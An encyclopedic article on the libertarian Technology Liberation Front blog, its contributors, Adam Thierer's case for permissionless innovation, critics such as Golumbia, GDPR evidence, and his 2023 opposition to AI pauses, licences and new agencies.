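# The Technology Liberation Front: a libertarian technology blog and its case against precautionary AI rules

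## The blog, its contributors and its work before AI

The Technology Liberation Front (TLF) is a libertarian American group blog about technology policy. Its motto is "keeping politicians' hands off the 'net and everything else related to technology". Adam Thierer, an analyst who has spent his career at conservative and free-market think tanks, started it on 14 August 2004. In its first decade, contributors wrote mostly about telecommunications, online speech, privacy, copyright and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the agency that regulates American broadcasting and telephone networks. Thierer also used the blog to promote "permissionless innovation", the view that people should by default be allowed to try new technologies without prior approval, and later used that view to argue against proposals to regulate artificial intelligence.

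### Founding and contributors

In the first post on the Technology Liberation Front, Thierer recalled that politicians had once promised to keep their "hands off the Net", and called the promise hollow. Lawmakers were by then writing or considering rules on spam, privacy, wireless spectrum, media ownership, internet telephony, online gambling and many other subjects. Thierer thought the existing policy blogs concentrated on a few of these issues, mainly copyright, and wanted a blog that covered the whole range and took every chance to "castigate" people who called for more government.

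The Technology Liberation Front was modeled on the Volokh Conspiracy, a group blog on which law professors, many of them libertarians, comment on legal news. Five years after the launch, Thierer described the plan as a "Volokh Conspiracy for Tech Issues", a shared outlet for think-tank analysts to post their research and react to the news. The first recruit, Tim Lee, was just out of college and writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington. At the start, Lee and Thierer argued about whether such a narrow blog had an audience. Lee's first post attacked DRM, the software locks that publishers put on digital files. By Thierer's account, Lee became the blog's most prolific and most popular writer, and the other contributors were "riding on his coat tails". Lee left in August 2009 to write his own blog.

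Three other early contributors did much of the blog's work. Jim Harper, a former congressional committee counsel who directed information policy studies at Cato, wrote about identity cards, biometrics and government surveillance. According to a profile on Truth on the Market, Harper later worked at the Competitive Enterprise Institute and became a nonresident fellow of the American Enterprise Institute. Jerry Brito redesigned the site and started its podcast. In September 2009 Brito took charge of a new technology policy programme at the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, and later wrote many of the blog's posts on Bitcoin. Berin Szoka joined in 2008 from the Progress & Freedom Foundation, where Thierer also worked, and founded a think tank called TechFreedom in January 2011. By March 2010 the blog had 21 bloggers, whose employers included the Reason Foundation,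 the Pacific Research Institute and the Washington Policy Center. Eli Dourado, Brent Skorup and Jennifer Huddleston joined later.

Thierer worked at several of the same institutions. He spent nine years at the Heritage Foundation from 1992, then worked at Cato, the Progress & Freedom Foundation (as its president) and Mercatus, and is now at the R Street Institute. The blog therefore came close to being an outlet for one professional circle, and it is fair to ask who paid for that circle's work.

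The About page of the Technology Liberation Front names no funders, but in 2009 and 2011 contributors advertised donor-backed summer fellowships for students at their own institutions. Google sponsored one program, with places at the Progress & Freedom Foundation, the Competitive Enterprise Institute and Cato, and later at TechFreedom. The other was the Charles G. Koch Summer Fellow Program, named after the industrialist and libertarian donor and run by the Institute for Humane Studies. Szoka had been a fellow there in 2000 and called himself a "Koch-head". Student stipends are small and are no evidence that a donor shaped any post. But Google had a direct interest in the advertising and privacy rules that these writers opposed, and the blog ran a series, "Googlephobia", about what its contributors saw as excessive fear of the company. Readers of that series would have wanted to know about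 the fellowships, which the blog announced openly.

### Readership

On the blog's fifth birthday, in August 2009, Thierer reported that it had more than 4,450 posts, more than 29,000 comments, 2,698 feed subscribers and 15,763 unique visitors a month. It had also passed a million page views since November 2006, or about 30,000 a month. These are small numbers for a national blog. Thierer put more weight on PageRank, Google's score for how heavily other sites link to a page. The TLF scored 7 out of 10, the same as Cato and the Volokh Conspiracy. Apart from searches and direct visits, most traffic came from other technology sites, such as Techdirt, Freedom to Tinker and Ars Technica. That suggests a specialist audience, many of whom probably wrote about the same subjects.

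The most-viewed post up to then, Harper's "Where to Get Your Fake ID", was an exception. It had 18,200 views, which Thierer credited to search terms. Thierer's review of a much-discussed book on the future of the internet had drawn 1,689.

### Cyber-libertarianism

The contributors called their outlook cyber-libertarianism. Two days before the blog's fifth birthday, Thierer and Szoka (2009) defined it in *Cyber-Libertarianism: The Case for Real Internet Freedom* as the view that individuals, companies and other groups should be free to follow their own tastes and interests online. They meant freedom from state action, both in speech and conscience and in contract, innovation and exchange. They held that a loss of either kind of freedom would eventually damage the other.

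They did not claim that markets always work. They used the term "code failures" for the digital equivalent of market failures, and argued that voluntary responses correct these failures better than government action does, mainly because voluntary responses come faster. Their idea of a market included Wikipedia and open-source software, but they rejected any attempt by lawmakers to favour open systems over closed ones, or the reverse. They borrowed the philosopher Robert Nozick's idea of a framework in which many kinds of community compete and no single model is imposed on everyone.

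Their list of early victories included Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which shields websites from most liability for what their users post, and the defeat of the Clipper Chip, a 1990s government plan for encryption that officials could unlock. They called their opponents "cyber-collectivists", meaning people who want the state or an elite to guide choices online in the name of the public interest. They applied the label to the law professors Lawrence Lessig, Tim Wu, Yochai Benkler and Jonathan Zittrain.

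### How the contributors argued

Net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike, was the blog's longest-running fight. Thierer and Szoka called rules that would force network owners to open their lines "infrastructure socialism". The blog's post index lists eight posts on 6 April 2010, the day a federal appeals court held that the FCC had no authority to police how the cable company Comcast managed its traffic.

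Skorup's 2017 posts show the blog's more technical style. The FCC had banned "paid priority", under which a website pays a provider to carry its traffic first. Skorup replied that the internet was already not a level playing field. Netflix, YouTube and Facebook can store copies of their material on servers close to their users, and big web companies spend millions a year on connections that avoid congestion. Video calls, live television and online games have nothing to store in advance, so a ban on paid priority favours services that can store their material. In another post Skorup argued that the FCC's 2015 rules hardly protected neutrality, since the judges who upheld them had noted that a provider could escape them by offering an openly "edited" service. The two arguments are slightly in tension, because the first assumes that the rules constrain providers who, according to the second,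 can escape them. They are consistent only if most providers would choose not to offer an edited service.

Some contributors came to disagree with each other. In 2014 Lee, by then at the news site Vox, described Netflix's payments to Comcast for a direct connection as part of a battle over the internet's future. Dourado replied on the TLF that Lee had overlooked how networks had been connecting to one another for years, and that there was "nothing unseemly" about the payments.

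Thierer and Szoka argued that privacy is a "subjective condition". In their view, people want different amounts of it, so no single rule will suit everyone, and limits on data collection can also restrict speech and cut the advertising income that pays for free websites. They preferred industry self-regulation and tools that let users decide for themselves. In September 2009, soon after Google gave the name Data Liberation Front to an engineering team that made it easy for users to take their data elsewhere, the TLF jokingly announced a trademark suit. It then praised the project, arguing that users who can leave don't need a regulator. Contributors did support limits on government access to data. In 2010 they backed tighter constitutional limits on official searches of electronic communications, and Harper wrote steadily against national identity schemes.

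In *The Future of the Internet and How to Stop It* (2008), Zittrain argued that open computers, on which anyone can run new software, were giving way to closed devices that their makers control from a distance, and that this would stifle invention. Thierer reviewed the book critically and continued to dispute its argument. A TLF headline from May 2010 included the phrase "more Zittrainian nonsense". The underlying reply, set out in the 2009 outline, was that open and closed systems should compete and the law should favor neither.

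Thierer and Zittrain debated Lessig's book *Code* in May 2009 with Lessig and the journalist Declan McCullagh, in an exchange hosted by the Cato Institute, as Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2009) explains. Zittrain's contribution, Cato Unbound's *How to Get What We All Want* (2009), was conciliatory. Zittrain wrote that the arguments over cyber-libertarianism were "more about emphasis" than ideology, and that the really anti-libertarian position was a separate call for more policing of the internet because of the crimes people commit through it. Three months later, Thierer and Szoka still classed Zittrain as a cyber-collectivist. Zittrain's reading seems more accurate, because both he and Thierer feared a less inventive internet and differed over whether companies or governments were more likely to cause it.

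The contributors disagreed on other issues. Thierer and Szoka admitted that cyber-libertarians were "deeply divided" over copyright, and not all of the contributors rejected licensing. When New York's financial regulator proposed a licence for Bitcoin businesses in July 2014, Brito called the draft "a step in the right direction", reasoning that states would regulate such firms anyway.

A licence is an *ex ante* rule, one that a firm must satisfy before it releases a product. *Ex post* remedies, such as lawsuits and recalls, come after a harm. *Preemption* occurs when federal law displaces state or local law. *Soft law* means standards, codes of conduct and negotiated best practices that guide behaviour without being legally binding. Thierer generally preferred *ex post* remedies and soft law, and argued in 2017 that soft law had already become the main way the United States governs new technology.

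### Golumbia's criticism

David Golumbia, an English professor at Virginia Commonwealth University who died in 2023, made the most sustained attack on this outlook. The University of Minnesota Press published his book *Cyberlibertarianism: The Right-Wing Politics of Digital Technology* in November 2024. According to the publisher's summary on Progressive Geographies' *David Golumbia, Cyberlibertarianism* (2025), the book traces right-wing ideology in the technical and social make-up of the digital world from its beginnings. Golumbia used "cyberlibertarianism" to mean the belief that democratic governments cannot or should not oversee digital technology. The Logos review *David Golumbia's Cyberlibertarianism* presents the danger as citizens losing the power to choose, through their governments, which technologies suit the society they want.

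Golumbia looked well beyond the TLF and included groups and writers who think of themselves as left-wing. An essay on The Living Library places the blog's members among the "overt libertarians" because they call themselves libertarians.

Thierer and Szoka's definition overlaps a good deal with Golumbia's. Both describe people who want the state kept away from the internet, but the writers disagree about what the state is. Thierer and Szoka regarded the "public interest" as a façade behind which unaccountable elites impose their will, while Golumbia saw government as the way ordinary people hold companies to account. One contributor to the Technology Liberation Front described the blog's purpose as defending the freedom to innovate, and to profit from it, because technology is how the human condition improves. Even if that is true, Golumbia's objection would still apply, because it is about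 who makes the decisions.

Golumbia also charged that talk of digital rights serves business. The Publishers Weekly reviewer of *Cyberlibertarianism* thought the book hit-or-miss but found this part the most persuasive. Golumbia's example was the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that in his account denounces regulation as government surveillance and keeps quiet about private companies. On privacy, the TLF similarly favored strict limits for officials and self-regulation for advertisers. Thierer and Szoka would have seen no inconsistency, since by freedom they meant freedom from the state. They could also have answered that regulation protects big firms. Thierer's collection of research on regulatory capture, the tendency of agencies to end up serving the industries they oversee, was the second most-read policy post in the blog's first fifteen years. Still, the blog's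 positions on net neutrality and online advertising suited Comcast and Google. That is a reason to check its arguments carefully, though it does not settle whether they were right.

### From group blog to index

The TLF averaged about 74 posts a month over its first five years. Between March 2010, when it reached 5,000 posts, and its seventh birthday in August 2011, it averaged fewer than 50. In its birthday post, the Technology Liberation Front (2011) reported a total of more than 5,800 posts and almost 34,400 comments, and conceded that "we've slowed down a bit". Comments fell faster than posts, to roughly half their earlier yearly rate.

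The group of writers shrank too. Skorup's list of the ten most-read posts of 2017 has five by Skorup, four by Thierer and one by Huddleston. The blog's *15 Years of the Tech Liberation Front* (2019) ranks the fifteen most-read policy posts since the founding, and only one dates from after 2014. In copies of the author feeds from April 2026, the newest post by Cord Blomquist, who had helped with the 2009 redesign, is from June 2011, and Harper's is from May 2013.

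Thierer's feed ends on 19 December 2024 with a video of a panel on AI policy in Donald Trump's second term. Most of the late entries are a paragraph or two linking to a column in The Hill, an R Street report, a podcast or an essay on the publishing site Medium. The latest activity in the feeds from 2026 is an edit on 3 April 2025 to a list of Thierer's AI writings. Those feeds do not cover every contributor, so someone else may have posted later.

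In July 2022, Thierer started a running list on the blog of work on AI, machine learning and robotics. The list has well over a hundred entries, but only six are listed as published on the Technology Liberation Front. A note at the top directs readers to Medium for anything newer.

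## How the argument for permissionless innovation works

### Where the phrase came from

Nobody is sure who first used the phrase "permissionless innovation". Some people credit Grace Hopper, a computer scientist and US Navy rear admiral, who remarked that it is easier to ask forgiveness than to get permission. Thierer looked for the phrase in Hopper's words and did not find it. Her remark seems to have been about bosses and authorities in general, not technology policy in particular.

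A more likely source is Vint Cerf, who helped design the internet's basic protocols and later worked for Google. In 2009 Cerf used the phrase to defend net neutrality. He argued that new web companies had succeeded because they did not have to negotiate special deals with internet providers, and that later companies should have the same chance. Internet engineers used the phrase in much the same way. Daigle (2014), in *Permissionless Innovation*, contrasted the internet with older telephone networks, on which only the operator could add a service. Tim Berners-Lee did not have to ask a central authority before building the web. Daigle was responding to a dispute over the draft outcome document of NETmundial, an internet governance meeting in Brazil. The draft endorsed permissionless innovation, which some commenters read as an attack on the rule of law and on intellectual property. Daigle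 replied that the phrase had always referred to innovators who respect local laws and technical standards.

Cerf meant innovation without permission from the companies that own networks, while Thierer means innovation without permission from governments. The law-and-economics scholar Geoffrey Manne argued in *Permissionless innovation does not mean "no contracts required"* (2014) that the phrase should cover only government permission. He reasoned that commerce runs on contracts, and that nobody complains about needing a landlord's "permission" to rent space. When he learned that Cerf had coined the phrase, he cheerfully accepted in an added note that the government-only meaning was the "bastardized" one. Because the phrase has two meanings, people on opposite sides of the net neutrality fight could both use it. Manne's argument has a gap, since the only broadband provider in town can stop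 a new service by refusing it, just as a regulator can. He conceded that permission imposed by a true monopolist might be a problem.

### The definition and its opposite

In a book named after the phrase, Thierer defined permissionless innovation as the notion that the law should generally permit experiments with new technologies and business models by default. The exception is an invention for which someone can make a "compelling case" that it will bring "serious harm to society". People can deal with any other problems later. In a talk that Thierer posted on the TLF in May 2017, the definition came with five assertions:

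1. Technological innovation is the most important single influence on long-term human well-being.
2. People learn valuable things from trial and error, and from adapting to change.
3. Limits on innovation should be a last resort.
4. Policy should respond to evidence of concrete potential harm and not to hypothetical worst cases.
5. Where government does need to act, flexible remedies after the fact are almost always better than rigid controls beforehand.

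The claims about well-being and learning are factual, and evidence could count against them. The other three are mostly rules for making decisions when evidence is limited. Thierer described the whole position as mild. He said that most people who use the phrase "permissionless innovation" mean something like "don't rush to regulate", and that they rarely ask to abolish any law or agency.

The opposing default is the precautionary principle, which has no single agreed wording. In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), a draft chapter posted on the TLF, Thierer quoted the Wingspread Statement, which participants wrote at a 1998 academic conference in Wisconsin. It calls for precautionary measures against threats to health or the environment even when science has not fully established cause and effect. Valdivia and Guston (2015), in *Responsible innovation*, quote a narrower 2005 version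 from a UNESCO commission on the ethics of science. It says that when human activities may lead to "morally unacceptable harm that is scientifically plausible ...", people should act to avoid or diminish that harm.

Thierer's summary of the principle is stricter than UNESCO's. In his version, the law restricts or forbids an innovation until its developers prove that it will do no harm to people, organisations, laws, norms or traditions. Hardly any product could pass that test. Under UNESCO's wording, the harm must be plausible and serious before anyone acts, and a warning label might be enough to "diminish" it, so a successful argument against bans does not automatically apply to labels. Thierer acknowledged in 2017 that precaution has stronger and weaker forms, listing outright bans, safety standards backed by recalls, compulsory labels and public education.

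### From the burden of proof to the recall

When nobody yet knows whether a product is safe, the law must still either allow it or forbid it, and the side that has to supply the evidence will usually lose. Thierer therefore puts great weight on the default. His 2023 study for R Street, *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right*, compares the choice to a criminal trial. Precaution treats new algorithms as guilty until proven innocent, while permissionless innovation presumes them innocent. The comparison is only partly persuasive. Courts presume innocence because most people think it worse to convict an innocent person than to free a guilty one, but blocking a good product is not always worse than releasing a bad one. That depends on how much good and how much harm are at stake, which differ greatly between a photo app and a new drug.

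Thierer favours release mainly because people learn from using things. Makers release a product, see where it fails and improve it, and their costs fall as they gain experience. A rule that forbids release until the maker has proved the product safe cuts off much of the information that would make it safer. It can also miss the real danger, since officials can write rules only against harms that somebody has foreseen. Thierer cites the writer J. Storrs Hall, who argued that American regulation "clobbered the learning curve" in nuclear power, nanotechnology and advanced aviation.

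Learning by trial and error depends on failures that appear quickly, that people can trace to the product, and that leave everyone able to try again. A phone app that crashes meets all three conditions. A chemical that causes cancer 20 years after exposure does not, because millions of people may have used it before anyone notices the harm.

Precaution also does harm that is harder to see than the harm from a dangerous product, because nobody can name the people an abandoned product would have helped. Thierer calls this "the hidden cost of saying no", a phrase he borrows from the astronomer Martin Rees. Approval procedures raise the cost of entering a market and make investors less certain of a return, so some products never reach the stage at which an official could reject them. The point is sound, but unseen harm is easy to assert and difficult to measure, so the argument needs evidence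 from places that have tried stricter rules.

The last step in the argument is to deal with the bad products that a permissive default lets through. Thierer relies on lawsuits over injuries and broken contracts, consumer protection law, federal agencies' recall powers and soft law. In a June 2023 post, Thierer cited that February's recall of Tesla's "full self-driving" software, which required an over-the-air update to more than 300,000 vehicles. The example favours the argument because Tesla could correct the software remotely. Lawsuits and recalls are less effective when the damage is permanent, when nobody can show who caused it, or when the company cannot pay.

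Recalls are also hard to classify as either precaution or permissionless innovation. In 2017 Thierer treated safety standards backed by recalls as a moderate kind of precaution, but in 2022 he listed recalls among the remedies that make permissionless innovation workable. The choice between the two defaults is therefore less stark than their slogans make it sound, and much of the disagreement is about which mix of rules suits which product.

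Thierer also opposes detailed advance rules because governments seldom revise them. *The Proper Governance Default for AI* cites a 2017 survey by the consultancy Deloitte finding that 68 percent of US federal regulations had never been updated. That is a good reason to build review dates into new rules. It is also a problem for Thierer, who wants existing agencies to handle new technologies under the regulations they already have.

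### The exception for grave harms

Thierer accepts precaution in some cases. In *The Proper Governance Default for AI*, he reserved the most extreme controls for harms that are "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic, or directly threatening to life and limb". Autonomous weapons qualified, and some police uses of algorithmic profiling perhaps did too. Nuclear and chemical technologies also needed limits, even outside the military.

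In a later conversation, R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview*, Thierer describes the harms that justify precaution as "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, and catastrophic". The earlier wording had "or" instead of "and". If any one condition is enough, an unlikely catastrophe can justify precaution. If a harm must meet every condition, an unlikely catastrophe never qualifies, however large it is, and neither does a disaster that builds up over decades, because it is not immediate.

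Neither wording works well taken literally. The "or" version would allow precaution against any tangible harm, such as a scratched table, though Thierer also asked that costs and benefits be properly weighed and that the response be proportionate. The "and" version would exclude many of the risks people insure against, including house fires. The interview remark was spoken, and it describes when the grounds for precaution are "higher", so it may not have been meant as a complete test. Still, anyone applying the doctrine has to choose one version, and that choice largely determines how the doctrine applies to existential risk from AI, which many worried people consider unlikely but too serious to ignore.

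### A worked example

An invented example, not taken from these authors, shows why the exception matters so much. Suppose companies want to release 100 products. Ninety-eight are safe and worth 10 each to society. The other two are harmful, and each does 50 of damage before a recall. Prior approval would cost 3 per safe product and have a 50% chance of stopping each harmful one.

With permission by default, society gains 980 from the safe products and loses 100 to the harmful ones, for a net gain of 880. With prior approval, each safe product is worth only 7, for a total of 686. On average one harmful product still gets through and causes 50 in damage, which leaves 636. Permission by default comes out 244 ahead, even though prior approval prevents half the harm.

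Now suppose that one of the two harmful products does irreversible damage of size *L*, and no recall can limit it.

| Case | Permission by default | Prior approval |
|---|---|---|
| Both harmful products do 50 of damage | 880 | 636 |
| One does 50 and the other does *L* | 930 − *L* | 661 − *L*/2 |

Approval now does better when *L* exceeds 538. A single product out of 100 has reversed the answer, even though the 98 safe products are unchanged.

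A lower probability of irreversible damage raises the threshold but does not remove it. If the probability is only 1 percent, approval is the better policy once *L* exceeds 53,800. Under the "and" version of the exception, the approval system could never be justified at those odds, however large *L* is. Thierer's unseen costs weaken the case for approval. If the approval process also discourages the makers of ten safe products from trying at all, the original threshold rises from 538 to 678.

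The example leaves out much, including what society learns from failures and the option of requiring approval only for the riskiest products. But it shows that the most important facts are how many good products a rule prevents, how often it stops bad ones, and how bad the worst outcome could be.

### The evidence from Europe

Thierer's main evidence for the economic cost of strict rules is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which took effect in May 2018. In a February 2023 post, first published on Medium, he called the law "a disaster for Europe" and wrote that its economic costs were no longer open to debate. The post quotes the abstracts of about ten studies. In one, companies exposed to the law lost 8 percent of their profits on average, while large technology companies were barely affected. In another, websites cut their use of outside technology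 suppliers by 15 percent in the week after enforcement began, and Google's and Facebook's relative shares rose. These changes had mostly faded by the end of 2018.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked the availability of 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store every three months from 2016 to 2019. About a third disappeared around the time the GDPR took effect, and the rate at which new apps entered the store fell by 47.2 percent.

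The apps that disappeared accounted for only about 3.3 percent of usage, which is why Joel Waldfogel, one of the study's four authors, called the exits "not a big deal" in Technology Policy Institute's *Joel Waldfogel on Privacy and Innovation*. He and his co-authors were more concerned about apps that developers never launched. The number of new apps that went on to reach 100,000 installations fell by 40 percent, which suggests that developers had not given up on only their worst ideas. Using a model of how users choose between apps, they estimated that the fall in new apps would eventually cut the benefit to consumers by 32 percent.

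It is uncertain whether the GDPR caused all this. Researchers would normally compare places that had the law with places that did not, but apps vanished at similar rates inside and outside the EU. In the following year, 42.1 percent of apps from EU developers left the store, compared with 37.7 to 50 percent of those from developers in six other countries, including India and Japan. Janßen and colleagues took this as a sign that the law's influence reached beyond Europe. They also pointed out that apps asking for sensitive personal data left faster than other apps, which is more consistent with an effect of a privacy law than with a general clear-out.

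Critics at the University of Oxford (2022) thought Google's removal of outdated and low-quality apps explained the drop in apps better than the GDPR did. Google had announced in December 2017 that it would require apps to meet newer technical standards. Google Play lost 116,654 apps in a single day in late March 2018, almost two months before the GDPR applied. Apple's store had no comparable drop, and Europe produced less than 18 percent of Google Play's revenue.

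This objection is strong against the figure for exits but weaker against the figure for new apps, because Janßen and colleagues found that new arrivals also fell by about half in Apple's store, which a purge by Google cannot explain. But the decline began before the GDPR took effect. Janßen and colleagues attribute this to developers preparing for the law, though an industry-wide slowdown could have produced the same pattern. The study is reasonable evidence that the law discouraged some new apps, but poor evidence that it destroyed a third of the market.

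Later research supports Thierer's claim that regulation harms innovation, though less strongly than he stated it. Martin and von Grafenstein expected to find modest effects at most when they began *Innovation and the GDPR*, a review published in February 2026. They rejected several well-known studies and doubted the one on apps, but still concluded that the law was doing significant harm to European innovation. In surveys of German companies by the trade association Bitkom, at least 56 percent of respondents each year since 2020 said the GDPR had made innovation projects fail or stopped them from starting. Studies of investment found that the monthly number of venture capital deals in the EU fell by 22 to 25 percent relative to American and earlier trends.

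The measured effects on products were much smaller. One analysis of German companies found no fall in total innovation up to 2020. Sales from entirely new products fell by 0.9 percent, while sales from improved versions of existing products rose by 1.8 percent. Most of the review's data ends around 2021, so the effects may have grown or faded since.

Thierer also uses the GDPR to help explain why Europe has no equivalent of Google or Apple. The studies don't support this much larger claim, because the law can have real costs without being the main reason that Europe fell behind. Both companies dominated their markets long before 2018, and Martin and von Grafenstein describe weak venture capital as a longstanding European problem. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites the law professor Anu Bradford's view that it is too simple to blame Europe's innovation gap on the GDPR. The paper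 also calls the supposed trade-off between regulation and AI progress "largely illusory", which is hard to reconcile with the 2026 review.

Applying these results to AI rules takes some care. The GDPR affects AI directly, because developers train many systems on personal data. In 2024, 24 percent of German information-economy firms said it hindered or prevented their use of AI, up from 13 percent in 2020. The finding that small and young companies suffer most probably applies to any complicated rule that covers everyone, but it is weaker evidence about a rule that covers only a few very large developers. The GDPR is also not a licensing system, since companies may process data without advance approval if they have a legal basis and follow its requirements.

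The review also complicates Thierer's preference for flexible rules. The GDPR sets out broad principles and leaves companies to work out how to apply them. Martin and von Grafenstein found that this had produced "paralysis more than flexibility", because companies faced large fines and did not know exactly what the law required. Soft law carries no such fines, but it can leave people just as unsure what counts as good behaviour.

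These studies mainly measure costs. Thierer admitted that the benefits of privacy are very difficult to measure, and Janßen and colleagues offered their estimate as a cost for policymakers to weigh against the law's other aims. In the worked example, the European evidence helps to estimate how much a rule costs and how many products it discourages, but it is almost no help in estimating the size of *L* or how often an AI rule would catch a dangerous system.

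### Responsible innovation

Some critics accept most of Thierer's economics but object to what it leaves out. Valdivia and Guston, writing for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, proposed "responsible innovation" as an alternative to both defaults. They wanted companies and laboratories to think about the social effects of their work while still designing it. Universities, for example, could set up centres to consider how research might affect inequality, the environment or existing law. They insisted that this was not a form of the precautionary principle and would give researchers more options.

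Valdivia and Guston's most important idea is "public value failure". Economists usually justify regulation by pointing to market failures, such as pollution that a factory does not pay for. Valdivia and Guston argued that innovation can also fail when markets work well, if the result damages widely shared values such as safety, privacy or choice. In their example, online tracking, advertisers and websites profit and users keep clicking, but privacy declines. Recalls and lawsuits do little about such harms, because no product has malfunctioned and it may be impossible to identify a particular victim.

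In *Permissionless Innovation*, an essay for the Federmann Cyber Security Center at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, Yuval Goldfus questioned the purpose of innovation. Thierer had defended it as the main source of economic growth and higher living standards. Goldfus replied that these are only means to happiness and flourishing, which they do not always increase. Goldfus also argued that new technologies arrive too quickly for anyone to study the effects of one before the next appears, and would accept slower innovation in return for better-informed decisions.

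The objection about ends is fair. The first assertion on Thierer's 2017 list is about "long-term human well-being", which is broader than growth and living standards, so evidence that people have grown richer does not by itself establish it. Goldfus is less fair about the policy, describing it as the removal of regulation by default, when Thierer's definition concerns new products and leaves most existing law in place. Both writers start from the fact that technology outruns legislation, but Thierer thinks governments should therefore rely on soft law, which people can revise quickly, while Goldfus thinks innovation should slow down. Andrew Maynard, a scholar of responsible innovation at Arizona State University, raises a similar worry about AI in Future of Being Human's *AI and the lure of permissionless innovation*, asking what could go wrong as people pry off "the guardrails of responsibility".

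Thierer replied to the responsible-innovation scholars on the TLF in July 2017, before Maynard's essay, and his tone was friendlier than in much of the blog's writing about its opponents. He urged supporters of permissionless innovation not to dismiss the movement as "repackaged Ludditism", and the scholars not to treat their critics as anarchists. Companies can build safety and privacy into their designs without being legally required to, and federal agencies had already negotiated voluntary guidelines for driverless cars, drones, facial recognition and many other technologies. Insurers, courts, standards bodies and public opinion also put pressure on companies. The Mercatus Center's *Soft Law* likewise presents soft law as the way to reconcile the two approaches.

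Thierer made this peace offer on the condition that the scholars' ideas not become formal regulatory proposals. That leaves open what should happen when a company profits by ignoring the voluntary guidelines. Thierer would wait for evidence of harm and then turn to the courts or an existing agency. Under Valdivia and Guston's account of public value failure, the government could step in even if the market was working and nobody had grounds to sue.

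## The case against AI licences, new agencies and pauses

In 2023 Thierer used the permissive default to argue against several federal and global proposals for AI. The TLF published short posts about the proposals, while the longer essays he lists, some of them co-written, appeared elsewhere. Other TLF contributors may not have shared his views.

### The six-month pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter to AI laboratories. The signatories, some of them eminent computer scientists, asked the laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the laboratories to use the time to write shared safety protocols, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop.

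Thierer replied on the TLF on 7 April. He described the proposal as a pause on the "deployment and research" of giant AI systems, but the signatories wanted a narrower pause that would have let companies keep selling and studying their existing models. In the same post he attacked Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who thought the letter too weak and wanted governments to be ready to destroy rogue data centres by airstrike. Thierer called this "quite insane" and added that Yudkowsky was even open to using nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky had written that governments should accept some risk of nuclear war to enforce a ban. The letter proposed neither airstrikes nor accepting such a risk.

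Thierer's case against the pause itself came mostly from an essay he wrote with Brent Orrell of the American Enterprise Institute and Chris Meserole of Brookings. They argued that many AI breakthroughs would take years to be developed and adopted, and that existing law could meanwhile deal with problems as they appeared. Thierer also quoted a milder objection from Bloomberg's editors, who found it "hard to see much harm" in a short pause that made people think about safety, but feared that it would grow into a general opposition to progress.

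In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, a study for R Street, Thierer (2023) also argued that pauses were futile because countries would not stop developing AI while their adversaries continued. The British government, for instance, had just set aside £900 million for AI computing, including a supercomputer.

Thierer was right that the laboratories would not stop, but the expectation of slow adoption now looks wrong. In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic withdrew a model the same week it released it widely, and Thierer wrote that millions of people were using it. Courts and recalls have much less time to catch up than the 2023 essay assumed.

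### Licences and an "FDA for algorithms"

An AI licence is government approval that a company must get before it develops or releases certain systems. Supporters often compare it to the approval that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must give new drugs before anyone can sell them. The idea reached a wide audience on 16 May 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models. That day Thierer published a Medium essay titled "Here Come the Code Cops". In September Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed a framework in which an independent body would license developers of advanced general-purpose models and of systems for risky uses such as facial recognition. In another Medium essay, Thierer called the framework an escalation of the "War on Computation".

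Thierer's central objection is to shifting the burden of proof onto developers. Some legal scholars had proposed treating AI systems as unlawful by default, so that developers would have to show that a product was harmless before releasing it. In the R Street study, Thierer argued that such a rule would greatly limit innovation. His argument is stronger against a licence for all algorithms than against one that covers only a few of the most powerful models and could require a company to pass specified tests.

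Thierer also opposed a broader agency. On 10 August 2023 The New York Times printed his letter against a proposed Digital Consumer Protection Commission, and he reprinted it on the TLF. Senators Lindsey Graham and Elizabeth Warren wanted the commission to license and police the largest online platforms. They argued that Congress had repeatedly created specialised agencies for powerful new industries, including railways and nuclear power. Thierer answered that American technology companies had flourished because the country abandoned older regulatory regimes that incumbents had captured. He wrote that plenty of agencies already covered the senators' concerns and that a new one would help China.

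Regulatory capture is a serious worry, and railway regulation is a standard example. But existing agencies can be captured too, including those Thierer would rather rely on.

Licensing has since moved from a framework to a bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in 2025. It would require developers of advanced AI to submit information about their models to the Energy Department for testing and approval before deployment. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, found it ominous that the department would also have to study how AI systems might reach superintelligence and recommend responses, possibly including nationalisation.

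### The existing-law argument

In a TLF post of 22 June 2023, "Is AI Really an Unregulated Wild West?", Thierer challenged the assumption that nobody governs AI. He pointed out that the federal government has 2.1 million employees and 50 independent commissions, and proposed checking whether existing rules worked before adding more. He named nine agencies, whose powers differ considerably in legal force.

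| Agency | What Thierer cited | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| National Institute of Standards and Technology | AI Risk Management Framework, January 2023 | Voluntary |
| Food and Drug Administration | Reviews of medical devices that use AI; recalls | Binding |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | Driverless-car guidelines since 2016; recalls | Recalls binding, guidelines voluntary |
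| Consumer Product Safety Commission | A 2021 report on its tools for AI risks; recalls | Recalls binding |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Its chairman's statement that it was moving to address AI in investing | A plan |
| Federal Trade Commission | Blog posts applying its power over unfair and deceptive practices | Power binding, posts advisory |
| Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) | A memo applying discrimination law to algorithms | Law binding, memo advisory |
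| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | A statement on algorithmic lending; a report on chatbots | Law binding, statement advisory |
| Justice Department, Civil Rights Division | A joint statement with three other agencies on algorithmic discrimination | Law binding, statement advisory |

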